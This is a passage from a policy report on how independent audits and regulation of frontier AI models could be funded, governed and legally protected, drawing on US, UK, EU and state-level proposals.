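Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. An official could send the strictest auditors to a company the president disliked, though drawing auditors by lot would make this harder.

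A pooled fund could avoid some of that risk. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, developers would pay into a fund run by an independent operator, which would choose and pay the assessors. Independent management could also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first. That fund shows that an outsider can manage developers' money. But it gave research grants, so it doesn't show that developers would keep paying for unwelcome audits.

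### Conditions for a FINRA-style regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The Standards Authority that three developers are now planning would keep the industry's role but have no federal supervisor.

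Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) support the idea on certain conditions in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Two of the three previously held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST. The paper's main condition is that a different body, with its own funding, should do each of three jobs.

1. *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for writing them.
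2. *Infrastructure* means shared testing tools. Developers could pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
3. *Evaluation* means running the tests. Institutions such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, could coordinate evaluators in governments, non-profits and universities.

The division makes sense because a company that pays for a testing tool has less influence on the result than one that pays for setting the pass mark, though it still has some. For example, if the shared software can send only one prompt at a time, evaluators will run fewer of the long, adaptive attacks that find the most flaws.

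Nguyen and colleagues also propose that a single multiyear contract cover both funding and access. Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can withdraw it. The contract would include models that a company uses only internally, and it would not allow the company to keep paying evaluators while quietly denying them access.

Confidentiality is a serious problem for this design. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most sensitive details. They would define these three levels before the first classified finding, because they expect secrecy to spread otherwise.

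They would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model on a particular day. Models change between tests, but process certificates had no detectable effect on emissions under Responsible Care. Certification would therefore have to depend mostly on the evaluations, and Nguyen and colleagues say that early evaluations would deserve only provisional confidence.

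Even a good structure can produce bad assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, partly for this reason. They do not say where the non-industry money would come from. Governments and foundations are the obvious sources, and either could stop paying.

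### Who would sit on the board

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas would keep an independent majority, but a majority of the independent governors and a majority of the industry governors would each have to approve any new independent governor. If the board had 10 industry governors, as FINRA's does, five of them could block any candidate. Thomas intends the rule to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry keep out people it fears.

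Thomas would raise the money through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer would then pay enough to threaten the budget. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. A hypothetical staff of 300 would therefore cost about $300 million, or 0.1% of a hypothetical $300 billion in spending on computing. The industry could afford that, but finding 300 suitable people who don't already work for a developer might be harder.

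FINRA is the only one of these models that has been in use for decades, and its record is mixed. A Fortune article (2026) noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren had repeatedly criticised FINRA and that self-regulatory bodies can at least appear to have conflicts of interest.

An article from the Cato Institute draws a different lesson from the same history. A 1934 law left US stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and penalties. A federal appeals court later found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

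A private AI regulator that could block a model would face the same constitutional limits. The government would have to review the regulator's most important decisions, and each review would reduce the speed that made the design attractive. The article therefore proposes several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, such as the federal cybersecurity agency for hacking risks. The government would keep the power to punish.

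The article concedes that developers might shop among these bodies for the most lenient one. A common federal minimum would limit this. The article also suggests that the bodies audit one another and that Congress require public data on their performance. These checks would be worth adding to any of the designs.

### The UK's roadmap

The UK government focused first on evaluators' skills. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion a year, and admitted that the quality of their work was unclear. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve that quality.

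- *Certify the process.* A firm could earn a quality mark for its way of auditing an AI system for bias, for example. DSIT worried that this would imply agreement on good practice where none existed, and that firms would find it harder to update a certified method. It also cited a survey about an older certificate for security products, which typically took six months to a year to get and cost too much for many firms.
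- *Accredit the firm.* The national accreditation service would check whether a firm was competent and impartial. But few standards existed for it to apply, and the firms offered such different services that one set of requirements would not suit them all.
- *Certify or register the people.* Individuals would show that they had the right knowledge and skills. DSIT thought this had the most promise in the near term, although it considered a regulated professional body premature.

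DSIT's reasoning fits AI red teaming well because skilled people can change their methods as models change, while a certificate for last year's method may soon be useless. But the work requires broad skills. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand attacks on models and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole system.

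The roadmap's main weakness is that it does not change who pays, so a certified auditor would still depend on the client for income. The auditor would also have a reason to be strict if a professional body could strike them off, but the UK has no such body for AI auditors yet.

The UK has a consortium, launched in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the first year's work is a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills evaluators need and a map of the information they need from clients. These would lead to a certification scheme, probably for AI auditors first. It is too early to say whether any of this has improved audits.

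The people doing this work have interests of their own. BCS, the professional institute that chairs the consortium, had earlier called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. The trade association techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI. Accountants also have a stake. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), the accountancy body's head of technology policy says existing assurance standards can apply to AI, though whether they are sufficient is still open to debate.

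DSIT has also looked for ways to let outsiders test confidential models. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluations. These could ease a developer's fear of leaks, but the developer would still decide whether to allow the test. DSIT promised £11 million for new assurance methods, enough to pay a little over a dozen engineers for a year at the salary Thomas suggests.

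According to DSIT, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired assurance firms with organisations using generative AI. The pilot was meant to develop common ways of testing, not to find out whether neutral matching makes evaluators report more honestly.

### Standards written by evaluators

Some evaluators have started to write rules for their own work. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. AVERI's plan has four "assurance levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A buyer would learn much more from such a scale than from the words "independently audited".

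The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes the evaluation groups METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can cite it when a developer offers too little access, but cannot make the developer agree.

AVERI hopes that customers and insurers will put pressure on AI companies. In Europe, the law may help. According to Fortune (2026), under the EU's code of practice, companies building models with "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access. The code is a guide to complying with the AI Act, and who counts as a suitable evaluator is open to dispute.

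The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but they have colleagues at these companies and may own shares in them. AVERI's independence would be easier to judge if it published how much of its money came from each company's staff.

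Evaluators gain when a standard calls for longer audits and deeper access, much as OWASP's sponsors gain from guidance that recommends more testing. Evaluators' rules on independence are more credible because they can lose them clients. For example, a rule that no evaluator may earn more than a tenth of its income from one developer would hurt many of the firms that adopted it.

Someone outside the trade could review such rules. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes standing boards for this purpose, arguing that governments had focused on testing models and neglected the system that keeps audits reliable. However, boards made up only of evaluators and developers would have the same conflicts of interest as the bodies they oversaw.

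### Bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues count three frontier AI bills. All three would let the federal government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, outlined their bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would prescribe the least of the three and set no binding federal safety standards.

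Evaluators inside a company could see models and tests that never reach the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a precedent, as it stations resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants. A resident evaluator might come to share the views of the company's staff, though regular rotation could reduce that risk. Pay is a bigger problem. Thomas points out that Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn $1 million a year, so developers might hire away evaluators the government had trained.

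An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for verification outside the labs and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. An earlier House draft would have relied on private verifiers licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A verifier that found a serious breach would have notified the US attorney general and participating states, which could then have gone to court.

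The government has already tried blocking models without a law designed for the purpose. Thomas writes that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, and Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government were satisfied with this approach. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. Published criteria and deadlines would make decisions more predictable, but the officials making those decisions would still answer to the president.

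Government testing can also lack an independent check. A June 2026 executive order, EO 14409, set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on government contracts and already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking.

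### State laws

Three states have moved faster than Congress, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, whose staff advised legislators on some of the laws.

- *Illinois* requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.
- *California* will convene working groups to write standards for auditors. It also bans anyone from offering AI audits without joining a state register.
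- *Virginia* has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

The main objection is that there may not be enough auditors to do the work these laws require. The Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", according to a column republished in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). A legal requirement may create the profession, as it has for other kinds of audit. In the meantime, the few available firms could charge high prices, or less qualified firms could enter the market. California's register would exclude some of the less qualified firms, but only if the state can recognise a good audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

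### Researchers whom nobody hired

Outside researchers who test a public chatbot without permission do not have to satisfy a client. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at Stanford on such testing. At the workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that outsiders bring more independence and a wider range of approaches.

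But outsiders who test a model can lose their accounts, because terms of service often forbid bypassing its safeguards. Software licences can also block comparisons between products, as NSS Labs found when CrowdStrike sued it. In an earlier federal report, NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, suggested that researchers might need protection from liability while auditors might need exposure to it. The threat of being sued over a careless report would give an auditor a reason to take care, but it would probably make a volunteer stop testing.

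Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and it is unclear how far "security research" covers tests for bias or dangerous advice. In 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to add an exemption to copyright law for such research on generative AI.

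Companies object that a researcher's attack can look just like a criminal's, and that a broad exemption would give criminals an excuse. A law could address much of this concern by protecting only people who avoid harming users, take no more data than they need and report what they find before publishing it. It could also stop a company from closing a researcher's account merely because the report was embarrassing.

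Legal protection would cost little and would let people look for problems that no client had thought to pay anyone to find. But it would not give them access to unreleased models or to developers' own test environments, where the incidents of summer 2026 began.
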